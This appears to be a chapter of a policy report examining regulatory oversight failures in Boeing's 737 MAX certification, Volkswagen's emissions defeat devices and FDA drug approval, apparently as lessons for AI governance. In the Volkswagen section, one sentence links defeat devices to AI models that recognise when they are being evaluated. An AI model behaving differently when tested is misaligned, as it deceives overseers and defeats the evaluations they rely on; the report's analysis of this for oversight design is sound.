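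Boeing had a strong commercial reason to present MCAS as a minor addition. Airlines wanted to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX without simulator training. Southwest Airlines had a contract that entitled it to a discount of at least $1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and nearly $400 million. These figures come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic majority's staff wrote after reviewing about 600,000 pages of records.

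In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system. They warned in their minutes that calling it a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". One of the Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA agreed with the plan.

Boeing already had evidence that an MCAS malfunction could be dangerous. In a simulator in November 2012, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that a pilot would respond within four seconds. In that time MCAS, which moves the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, would move it a little over one degree, and Boeing expected a pilot to overcome that easily.

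Test flights then showed that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016, the head of the MAX programme and its chief project engineer approved a redesign of MCAS that let it work at low speeds too and move the stabiliser further. Hours later, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all mention of MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

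Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the more powerful version of MCAS failed. After a test flight that June, one of the FAA's representatives at Boeing raised concerns about false sensor readings and MCAS working against the pilot. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and he did not pass them on to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot countering the software might gradually end up with the stabiliser badly out of position, as happened on both fatal flights.

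The table shows who knew what before the first crash, according to the House committee and the Transportation Department's inspector general.

| Group | What they knew about MCAS |
|---|---|
| Boeing's chief project engineer | Had approved the stronger version, but did not know that it used one sensor, could activate repeatedly or had defeated a test pilot in the simulator |
| FAA representatives at Boeing | At least four knew about the simulator test, and none is known to have told the FAA |
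| FAA flight-test staff | Knew that Boeing had made it stronger |
| Key FAA certification engineers | Did not know about the change |
| FAA officials responsible for pilot training | Did not know about the change |
| Airline pilots | Mostly did not know that the software existed |

Boeing had mentioned the change in briefings to various FAA staff but played down its importance, according to *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021). The FAA began its first detailed review of MCAS in January 2019, after the Lion Air crash. Its managers were still considering the report from that review when the Ethiopian aircraft crashed two months later. They never finished the report because they considered it "overtaken by events".

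### Concealment, scattered knowledge and lost skill

The clearest case of concealment concerns a different feature of the MAX, an alert that was supposed to warn pilots when the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines, and planned to fix the fault in 2020. One of the FAA's representatives at Boeing consented to the delay. A year after the discovery, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

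Boeing's silence about the simulator test is harder to classify. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure considers it concealment but accepts that no rule required Boeing to share the result. In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training officials about MCAS. Prosecutors charged one of them, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

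A legal duty to disclose would help with facts like these, because the test results and problem reports had been written down. The FAA already had the power to demand documents, but its staff did not know to ask for these.

Disclosure alone would not have been enough, since the FAA's flight-test staff knew that MCAS had become stronger. To see the danger, somebody had to combine that fact with the system's reliance on a single sensor, the slow pilot response in the simulator and the omission of MCAS from the manual. Nobody at the FAA knew all four facts, and neither did Boeing's chief project engineer. He told the committee that he relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

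The paperwork made the facts harder to piece together. The MAX was the twelfth revision of an aircraft first certified in 1967, and under the FAA's rules for modified designs, Boeing did not have to prove again that unaffected parts complied. Many of its documents were therefore updates to older ones, and the description of MCAS was spread among them. Boeing's summary of the hazards reached the FAA too late to influence the design, and the assumptions behind it stayed in internal documents. Boeing's procedures also discouraged its FAA representatives from calling the agency. They had to try to settle problems inside the company first and report any conversations with FAA engineers.

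A small team with access to both Boeing and the FAA could have put the relevant facts together. Hayek described a different problem, in which the facts are unspoken or divided among thousands of people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that FAA technical staff would probably have demanded a special analysis of the stabiliser's new use if they had known the details, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

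That judgment assumes that FAA staff would have recognised the danger, but they may not have. The mistaken four-second response time could get through without Boeing hiding anything, because it came from the FAA's own guidance for test pilots, parts of which dated back to 1968. Test pilots, unlike airline pilots, know which fault is coming. The reviewers found no research to support the figure, and a NASA study had found that working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the problem.

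The FAA also lacked people who could challenge the analysis. It had very few specialists in how pilots interact with machines, and some engineers in the office overseeing Boeing had little experience. They needed the skill to judge calculations such as Boeing's estimate of how often a failure it had classed as "hazardous" would happen. The rules allowed such a failure no more than once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing met this limit partly by assuming only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in the flight conditions where the failure was hazardous, so the system itself could fail a thousand times as often and still pass. The reviewers objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing test flights, and that the industry does not normally use it this way.

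Delegation may have contributed to the FAA's shortage of skill, because engineers learn how a system works by examining it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review suggested that FAA engineers may have lacked the technical insight to judge compliance because they had been too little involved. A lack of knowledge in turn gives an agency more reason to delegate. The FAA also relied on Boeing to identify which changes were significant, and because Boeing did not list MCAS among them, the FAA did not concentrate on it.

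### Pressure on the FAA's representatives

Boeing surveyed its FAA representatives in 2016, at the height of the certification work. Of those who replied, 39 per cent said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent were worried about what would happen if they reported it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. The survey does not link pressure to any particular certification finding or show that representatives approved anything unsafe. The true share who perceived pressure could be higher, because people who fear the consequences of reporting it may not admit to it in a company survey.

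Gates reports that the inspector general later found documented cases of Boeing managers pushing representatives to approve work without enough time to review it. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Boeing would have owed Southwest about the same amount for each aircraft if the FAA had required simulator training.

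FAA employees had similar worries about their own managers. In a draft internal survey from February 2020, 49 per cent of those who replied did not expect the agency to address safety concerns, and 43 per cent thought it delegated too much to industry. The House committee also found that managers had overruled FAA specialists and sided with Boeing, for example over lightning protection on the 787. It concluded that Boeing had captured the regulator. The inspector general, however, reported in 2020 that there was no evidence so far of an improperly close relationship, although some FAA staff thought their executives were too deferential, according to Intelligent Aerospace's *Boeing kept FAA in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes* (2020).

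The problem continued while the MAX was grounded. To replace a doubtful assumption with data, the FAA used simulator tests to measure pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure. Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had improperly influenced those tests.

### Investigators who do not certify aircraft

Aviation also has ways of finding faults that do not depend on the people who approved the design. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which some people want to copy for AI, investigates aircraft crashes in the United States. Its investigators can enter premises, take wreckage and demand documents and testimony. The board cannot write rules, ground aircraft or fine anyone. It publishes a probable cause and makes recommendations, which the Transportation Department must answer within 90 days but may reject.

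A regulator that investigated its own approvals would have a reason to blame the pilots. The NTSB began in 1967 as part of the Transportation Department, and Congress made it fully independent in 1975 so that it could criticise the department's agencies. US law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies less reason to withhold information.

The board still needs the industry's expertise. It invites manufacturers, airlines and unions to supply technical staff to an investigation, but excludes their lawyers and does not let them write the conclusions. Boeing's engineers may therefore help explain why a Boeing aircraft crashed. The board is better protected against a slanted account than the FAA was during certification, because it also has the wreckage, flight recorders and other parties with different interests.

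Indonesia and Ethiopia led the investigations of the MAX crashes, and the NTSB took part because the aircraft was American. In September 2019, the NTSB recommended that the FAA change how it judges assumptions about how pilots respond to malfunctions. Boeing's tests of pilots' responses to an MCAS malfunction had left out the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same time.

Confidential reporting is meant to find problems earlier than accident investigators, who usually start work after people have died. In December 1974, a TWA crew approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too soon and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction six weeks earlier and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

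The FAA set up a reporting scheme, then asked NASA to run it from 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. The FAA also offers limited immunity. If it discovers a violation some other way, it will not fine or suspend a pilot who reported the event to NASA within ten days, provided the violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The pilot must also have had no proven violation in the previous five years.

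This arrangement gives people a reason to report what they might otherwise keep to themselves, but it has limits. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports does not show how common a problem is. Once NASA has removed the names, investigators cannot easily ask follow-up questions. And pilots had never heard of the faulty software before the Lion Air crash, so they could hardly have reported a problem with it.

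Safety information also has to reach crews quickly. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit worked out that the crew should cut electrical power to the stabiliser, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the remedy. The next crew took off without knowing it, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times. A confidential report to a distant agency would not have reached the next crew overnight.

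### The reform law and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, including how it might fail. The FAA must check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on critical systems, and must approve each person who will act for it inside a company. The law also allows larger fines for pressuring these people. It requires better documentation of safety assessments and more attention to human behaviour (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries*, 2026).

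These measures deal most directly with concealment. Combining scattered facts and rebuilding the regulator's skill depend more on how the FAA hires and organises its staff. In its 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, the DOT Office of Inspector General doubted that the agency's oversight could identify the next serious risk at Boeing.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the panel for a repair and that the aircraft had left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The workers had not recorded the removal, so investigators had to rely on photographs, interviews and the panel itself. In June 2025, the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate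 training and supervision, and found that weak FAA oversight had contributed.

The 2020 law had also required an outside review of delegation. That review, the FAA expert panel's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, came out in February 2024, seven weeks after the accident. The panel found that Boeing had reorganised its ODA unit to make interference harder, but that managers could still retaliate against FAA representatives through their pay and layoff ranking. It also found that many employees doubted that the company's internal reporting system would keep them anonymous.

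In October 2024, the inspector general criticised the FAA for having no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories and for not showing how it would resolve allegations of pressure on the agency's representatives, according to Anchorage Daily News' *FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024).

The FAA had meanwhile taken back one of Boeing's delegated tasks. The agency must issue an airworthiness certificate for each new aircraft, confirming that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly. The FAA stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued them in alternate weeks, which the agency said would let its inspectors spend more time watching production.

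In July 2026, after an eight-month safety review, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing all the certificates for both models (Walsh 2026, *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications*). Whether the decision was wise depends on how inspectors use the time this frees. A final check of a finished aircraft may miss a bolt hidden behind a wall panel, but an inspector on the factory floor is more likely to notice workers opening panels without recording it.

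On 20 October 2026, the FAA approved the 737 MAX 10, the first airliner certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law. Boeing had added a system to detect false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence mistaken stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines must make the same changes to existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*.

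By mid-2026, the FAA had acted on twelve of the inspector general's fourteen recommendations from 2021. One of the two still open is to set clearer procedures for the officials who assess pilot training. The other is to change the rules for modified designs, under which the FAA had certified the MAX as a version of a 1967 aircraft.

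## Volkswagen's diesel emissions tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the laboratory emissions test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. The regulators who approved the cars therefore had accurate laboratory measurements of the exhaust, but these did not represent emissions on the road. The FAA's problem with the 737 MAX was different, because it relied on an assumption about how quickly pilots would react to a fault.

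In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat on diesel emissions tests. The company then admitted that 11 million of its diesel vehicles worldwide contained the software, according to the European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019). The cars sold in the United States emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides (NOx) in normal driving, according to the EPA's *Volkswagen Violations*. These gases form when an engine burns fuel, and they damage people's health.

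### How the software recognised the test

A manufacturer needs an EPA certificate for each group of models it sells in the United States, and California issues its own. To get one, the manufacturer tests a car and submits the results. A driver runs the car through a fixed sequence of speeds on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that turn under its wheels. The sequence is public, so every manufacturer knows how its cars will be driven in the test.

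Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed a statement of facts with the US Department of Justice. It admitted that supervisors had realised in 2006 that they could not offer a diesel engine that both met the new US emissions limit and appealed to customers. Engineers working for them wrote software to recognise the published test sequence. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's accusation, which lists some of the clues the software used, including speed, air pressure, how long the engine had been running and the position of the steering wheel. The engine ran in a clean mode when these matched the test and in a mode that polluted far more when they did not.

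Some engineers objected. In November 2006 a supervisor told them to go ahead and not to get caught.

Cheating also made some of the cars more convenient to own. The larger engines cleaned their exhaust by injecting a urea solution. Because the cars used less of it on the road, Volkswagen could fit a smaller tank, which left more room in the boot, and owners could go longer between services.

In 2012 parts began to fail in some of the cars with smaller engines. Engineers suspected that these cars were staying in the clean mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at distinguishing tests from road driving, partly by checking for movement of the steering wheel, which stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen installed the new version in existing cars during maintenance and told regulators and customers that it was an improvement.

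US law calls such software a defeat device. The term covers any part of the design that senses conditions such as speed or temperature and weakens the emission controls in normal use, unless an exception applies, such as protecting the engine from damage. Manufacturers had to describe and justify every feature that weakened the controls like this, so the EPA depended on them to reveal the features that might be illegal.

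### Why the laboratories missed it

The laboratories measured the exhaust correctly, but a test is useful to a regulator only if behaviour during the test predicts behaviour outside it. Suppose one car model in ten has a defeat device, and clean and cheating models both pass the laboratory test 98 per cent of the time. A model that passes still has a one in ten chance of cheating. Now suppose a cruder road test passes 90 per cent of clean models and 10 per cent of cheating ones. A model that passes has about a 1 per cent chance of cheating, and one that fails has a 50 per cent chance. The road test is much more useful, even though it fails more clean models. The same reasoning applies to AI models that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

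Repeating the laboratory test would not have helped, because a car with a defeat device would pass again. US regulators already repeat about 15 per cent of manufacturers' tests, some chosen at random. The back-checks in Gujarat worked because a chimney's emissions did not depend on who sampled them.

Experts already knew that diesel cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. In 2011 the European Commission's research centre reported that road emissions averaged four to seven times the limits on some routes. The discrepancy had possible innocent explanations, such as that urea systems work poorly when the exhaust is cool, as it often is in slow traffic. The European Parliament's *Inquiry into emission measurements in the automotive sector* (2017) found that officials generally did not suspect defeat devices in European cars, and that most member states did no extra tests to explain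 the discrepancy.

Regulators had some reason for suspicion. The EPA had sued Volkswagen over defeat devices once before, and the company settled in 1974 for $120,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016, *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*).

### Three cars on the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could have low NOx emissions. US limits were stricter than Europe's, so it looked for proof in European diesels sold there. In November 2012 it invited proposals to test them on the road. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000, with several options, and received $69,387.

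They tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW between March and May 2013, using portable equipment that measured each car's exhaust as it drove. The university already specialised in diesel engines. The European Court of Auditors later put the price of such equipment at around €80,000, so the grant alone would hardly have paid for a set.

The engineers had planned to work in West Virginia and Florida, but they moved to California because they could find cars there. The California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator, then let them use its laboratory, so they could compare each Volkswagen's road results with a standard test of the same car. Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers, says serendipity "played a major role".

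The table gives the results from *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) for five routes in cities, on motorways and in the hills.

| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Jetta | About half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Passat | Just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
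| BMW | No test | Within the limit, except about 10 times in the hills |

The engineers ruled out several ordinary explanations. They checked the cars for fault codes and compared the portable equipment with the laboratory's instruments. They started the road tests with warm engines, which normally pollute less than cold ones. They also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. Its emissions averaged six times the limit, although the car met the limit when cruising on flat roads.

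Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating and warned against generalising from three cars. ICCT (2014) combined their data with European measurements, covering 15 diesel cars and 97 trips. These reports made the discrepancy public a year before the scandal but did not identify its cause.

### How the regulators got an explanation

The California Air Resources Board, working with the EPA, ran more tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions. The company's staff blamed driving patterns and technical problems, and offered fixes. In December 2014 Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall.

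The regulators then threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models, which would have kept the cars off the US market. On 19 August 2015, a Volkswagen employee disobeyed instructions from supervisors and told California officials that some cars treated their exhaust differently on a dynamometer. The company formally admitted the defeat device on 3 September. Around the same time, about 40 employees of Volkswagen and its subsidiary Audi deleted thousands of documents.

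The larger engines show how much difference a new test made. In January 2015 California refused to certify the 2016 versions until Audi confirmed that these engines did not have the same problem. Audi's staff did so on 24 March, and California approved the cars the next day. After Volkswagen's confession, the California Air Resources Board (2015) tested an Audi and a Volkswagen with new screening methods as well as the standard cycles. On 2 November the EPA accused the company of using defeat devices in the larger engines too. Volkswagen denied this the same day, but Audi conceded it less than three weeks later.

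Volkswagen agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal fine and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Other settlements required the company to repair or withdraw most of the affected cars in the United States.

### The mostly legal gap in fuel use

Carmakers could also get better test results without a defeat device, mostly by legal means. In Europe's old laboratory test, some exploited loose rules on tyre pressure, test weight and brake adjustment, or disconnected the alternator. The car then burned less fuel and so emitted less carbon dioxide.

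The gap grew as the European Union tightened its carbon targets. Between 2001 and 2016 the official emissions of the average new car fell by almost 31 per cent, but estimates based on drivers' fuel records fell by only 9 per cent. Road emissions were 7 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and 40 per cent above it in 2016.

*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2021) examines whether this gaming harms car buyers. Misleading ratings lead some buyers to choose the wrong car. But gaming costs carmakers less than better engineering, and competition makes them pass some of the saving on to buyers.

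Suppose meeting a carbon target honestly adds €800 to a car's price and saves its owner €500 in fuel. If the manufacturer games the test at no cost, the buyer misses the fuel saving but avoids the higher price, and is €300 better off. Only buyers who chose the car because of its false rating may lose from a mistaken choice. In simulations based on the European car market, Reynaert and Sallee found that the effect on prices was often about ten times as large as the loss from mistaken choices, and that buyers gained overall even when they believed the false ratings.

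The result concerns buyers, but a carbon target is meant to protect everyone else. The result also suggests that regulators cannot count on customers to expose gaming. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that such a target roughly triples what a single firm gains by gaming while its rivals stay honest, so regulators should expect more gaming when they tighten a target.

The European Union began replacing its old test with a longer and faster one in September 2017. Manufacturers soon had a reason to declare higher emissions than they measured, because the Commission had proposed setting later targets as percentage cuts from a 2021 starting point based on the new test. If a company's cars emit 100 grams a kilometre but it declares 104.5, a 30 per cent cut gives it a target of about 73 grams instead of 70. In results for 114 vehicles, declared values were on average about 4.5 per cent above measured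 ones. The Commission decided to base the starting point on measured values. New models must also carry a device that records how much fuel they use.

### Who chose the European testers

The campaign group Transport & Environment (2016) pointed out that a manufacturer could seek approval for a new model from any of the 28 national authorities and then sell it throughout the European Union. The manufacturer also chose and paid the technical service, the organisation that ran or witnessed the test, usually in the manufacturer's laboratory. The authorities earned fees from approvals too. Like Gujarat's auditors before the reform, both the authorities and the technical services had a reason to keep the business of the companies they checked.

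Transport & Environment calls this capture, but the payments do not explain how the defeat device passed the test, since an independent tester would have recorded the same low figure. In the United States, where the fraud came to light, manufacturers run their own tests without a witness. The payments do more to explain why European authorities did little beyond the minimum. Transport & Environment concluded from their testimony to the European Parliament that none had checked cars outside the approval test or enforced the 2007 ban on defeat devices. By early 2019 no member state had penalised a manufacturer for breaking the approval rules, although Volkswagen and Audi had paid German states €1.8 billion on other grounds.

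### Road tests and checks on cars in use

The European Union added a road test to its approval process from September 2017. A car carries portable equipment that measures its emissions as it drives in traffic in a town, in the countryside and on a motorway. The first road limit for diesels was 168 milligrams of NOx a kilometre, about twice the laboratory limit of 80. It later fell to 114.4. The remaining margin above the laboratory limit allows for the lower accuracy of portable equipment.

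Traffic makes each trip different, and the European Commission (2017) said it had designed the test with "a certain degree of unpredictability". But the test's published boundaries exclude aggressive driving and temperatures below minus 7°C, so a manufacturer could design a car to be clean inside those boundaries and dirty outside them. Carder and colleagues had suggested "surprise" cycles, or cycles that change periodically. Regulators can publish the emissions limit, which engineers need to know, without announcing every condition in which they will check it. The EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks within a week of accusing Volkswagen.

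Manufacturers must also now tell European authorities how their emission controls change with conditions. If a later test reveals an undeclared change, the manufacturer has broken the rules, even if nobody can prove what it intended.

A manufacturer can prepare the car it submits for approval, but it has less control over one that a customer has driven for three years. Authorities must therefore test some cars already in use. Since 2020, separate market surveillance bodies have also had to test one vehicle for every 40,000 registered, and at least a fifth of these tests must cover exhaust emissions. On 2016 sales, the Netherlands would have to test the emissions of only three cars a year. The Commission's research centre also planned to test 40 to 50 models a year. The Commission can now suspend approvals, order recalls and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 a vehicle, but it cannot impose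 a fine if a member state has already done so.

Roadside sensors, which measure the exhaust of passing cars, are less accurate than portable equipment but can test far more vehicles. The TRUE Initiative (2025), which the ICCT and the FIA Foundation set up after the scandal, began using them in London and Paris in 2017. Neither the driver nor the manufacturer knows when a car will pass a sensor.

### What later measurements show

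Diesels approved under the European Union's Euro 5 standard emitted about 800 milligrams of NOx per kilometre on the road, compared with a laboratory limit of 180. The first Euro 6 models emitted about 450, compared with a limit of 80. By November 2018, 463 types of diesel on sale in Germany had met the road limit of 168. TU Dresden (2025) reports that roadside measurements from 2013 to 2023 confirm the improvement, and that the road test eventually brought diesel NOx emissions into compliance with the rules.

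In *On-road vehicle emissions measurements show a significant reduction in black carbon*, Ježek Brecelj, Gregorič and colleagues (2025) followed diesels through traffic in a vehicle carrying instruments, and also found that recent ones emitted much less NOx and soot. Some of the newest cars emit so little NOx that Yang, Rushton and Tate (2025) examined whether roadside sensors could still measure it reliably, in *Detected or not?*.

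Older cars remain a problem. ICCT's *Reassessment of excess NOx from European diesel cars* examined diesels from many manufacturers that were approved before the road test was introduced. Emissions were suspiciously high in 85 per cent of tests of Euro 5 cars and 77 per cent of tests of Euro 6 cars, according to the FIA Foundation's *True data supports revelation that 13 million vehicles on Europe's roads*. In at least 40 per cent of tests, emissions were so high that the ICCT thought the cars almost certainly had settings that courts might now treat as defeat devices. Recalls in Europe mostly changed only the software. When motoring clubs tested nine recalled cars, NOx had fallen by an average of 25 per cent, to about 590 milligrams a kilometre at motorway speeds.

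The ICCT reports that some newer diesels certified to the strictest standards still emit two to four times the NOx limit on the road. In the United States, roadside measurements found that Ford diesel pickups exceeded the limit by more than Volkswagen's cars had, according to the FIA Foundation's *Ford diesel pickup trucks are the highest NOx emitter of its kind*. A roadside sensor cannot distinguish a defeat device from a worn part or an owner's tampering with the exhaust, so regulators would have to examine the trucks to find the cause.

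## Drug approval and advisory committees at the US Food and Drug Administration

When a company develops a new drug, not even its own scientists know whether it works or whom it will harm. This differs from the Volkswagen and Boeing cases, in which Volkswagen's engineers knew what their cars emitted on the road and Boeing's test pilot knew how slowly he had responded to a fault. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would learn very little by asking the drug company's scientists. Instead, US law bars the company from selling the drug until it has produced evidence of the drug's effects.

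The FDA reviews full reports of the drug company's studies and weighs the drug's benefits against its risks, according to *U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, a review written for emergency physicians. It does not test drugs itself. *Analysis of Postapproval Clinical Trials of Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration* explains that the agency has traditionally wanted at least two adequate and well-controlled trials. In a controlled trial, researchers give one group of patients the drug and another group a placebo or an existing treatment, usually choosing at random who gets which. Before the trial, the company normally discusses the design with the FDA and writes down which result will count as success.

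### Committing to a test in advance

A firm that only has to report what it knows may do best to say little, or to avoid learning more. A drug company gains nothing from either, because it cannot sell a drug without trial results. The FDA in effect treats a missing trial as a failure, just as the sceptical agency in the pesticide example treated each missing test.

It also matters that the company chooses the test before it knows the outcome. Under the usual statistical standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to work in any one trial. Its chance of passing two trials is 0.025², or 1 in 1,600. If the company could run twenty trials and show the FDA only the best two, that chance would rise to about 9 per cent.

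Announcing the design of a drug trial does much less harm than announcing an emissions test. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew the test in advance and its cars could detect when they were being tested, which a drug cannot do. A drug company can still choose trial patients who are younger or healthier than those who will later take the drug. This is one reason for the FDA to examine the design.

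After the trials, the company again knows more than the regulator. *Consequences to patients, clinicians, and manufacturers when very serious adverse drug reactions are identified* examines products that turned out to have very serious side effects. In cases involving four of the drugs, three manufacturers paid $1.7 billion in criminal fines, partly for failing to tell the FDA and doctors about serious reactions. The maker of another drug, aprotinin, did not disclose a safety database at a meeting of FDA advisers. The researchers chose the products for their side effects, so the study does not measure how common concealment is. But its cases show that an agency that can demand new evidence still needs the power to punish companies for hiding it.

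### Harms that trials miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 patients take it during the trials. The trials have about a 26 per cent chance of producing even one case (1 − 0.9999^3,000). The company would need about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If two million people later take the drug, about 200 will suffer liver failure.

Even a much more common harm can go unnoticed if patients often suffer it without the drug. Suppose 1,500 patients take a drug and 1,500 take a placebo, and one in a hundred would normally have a heart attack during the trial. If the drug causes one extra heart attack per thousand patients, the expected number is 15 in the placebo group and 16 or 17 in the drug group. Researchers could not distinguish that difference from chance, although this harm is ten times as common as the liver failure.

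The Hospitalist reports that most of the trials on which the FDA bases approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Trials this short will miss a harm that takes a year to appear, however many patients they enrol.

*Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs and biological medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, for a median of almost 12 years. The FDA took 123 safety actions on 71 of them, or 32 per cent. It added 61 boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a drug's label, and issued 59 safety communications, and three products left the market over safety concerns. The median time from approval to the first action was 4.2 years.

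The FDA may have been right to approve a drug that later needed a warning. Many drugs are worth taking despite a newly discovered risk, and the small number of withdrawals suggests that the FDA usually thought so. But doctors had typically prescribed these drugs for four years without a warning they would have wanted.

The FDA can also accept weaker evidence to get a promising drug to patients sooner. Under accelerated approval, a company may show that its drug changes something expected to predict a benefit, such as the size of a tumour, before it shows that patients live longer or feel better. Downing and colleagues found that these drugs had safety actions at 2.2 times the rate of other drugs, after allowing for other differences. Of 52 new cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2011 to 2020, 36 (69 per cent) later had a safety action, according to *Postmarket Safety Actions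 for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*. This figure is not comparable with Downing and colleagues' 32 per cent because it includes routine additions to the label, which they did not count. Two of the 52 drugs left the market for safety reasons.

### Approvals just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the FDA to review their applications, and in return the agency has promised to decide by set deadlines. By 2008 the fees covered about half the cost of reviewing new drugs, and the agency aimed to decide 90 per cent of applications within ten months.

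The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Zucker and Avorn, reported in 2008 that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found errors in their data, and Carpenter published corrected figures while pointing out mistakes in the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety Risks* reports that, of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, 15 per cent later received a boxed warning for severe problems or left the market, compared with 5 per cent of 226 others. Those percentages represent roughly 13 and 11 drugs respectively, so reclassifying a few warnings can change the result noticeably.

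Reviewers may have run out of time and approved drugs they would otherwise have studied further. The drugs still undecided near a deadline may also have been riskier from the start, because difficult applications take longer to review. Downing and colleagues found a similar pattern, with 1.9 times the rate of safety actions for near-deadline approvals, but this is only partly independent confirmation because the two sets of drugs overlap. Among drugs reviewed in under 200 days, the rate was less than half the usual one. A quick review is evidently not dangerous in itself, perhaps because the FDA can decide quickly when the evidence is clear.

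### The unseen cost of delay

Patients may also die waiting for a drug that turns out to work. Critics of the FDA charge that it gives these deaths too little weight because few people notice them. Reporters can interview the families of patients killed by a drug, but when a good drug arrives late, most relatives of those who died waiting never learn that a treatment might have helped.

Suppose a drug has an 80 per cent chance of saving 500 lives a year and a 20 per cent chance of killing 300 people before the FDA withdraws it. Another year of trials would show which it does. On average, 400 people would die because of the wait, compared with 60 if the FDA approved the drug at once. But an official who approves it risks 300 deaths that everyone will trace to that decision, and would probably hear few complaints about waiting.

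*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues for faster access to treatment, relying on two studies from the 1970s. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman examined the 1962 law that made companies prove their drugs worked. He concluded that it had greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety, and had left consumers worse off. A year later, Wardell documented a "drug lag", in which drugs became available in other developed countries before the United States. The paper also cites a calculation that the FDA should accept a 24 to 28 per cent chance of approving a useless drug for pancreatic cancer, instead of 2.5 per cent, because dying patients lose little by trying one.

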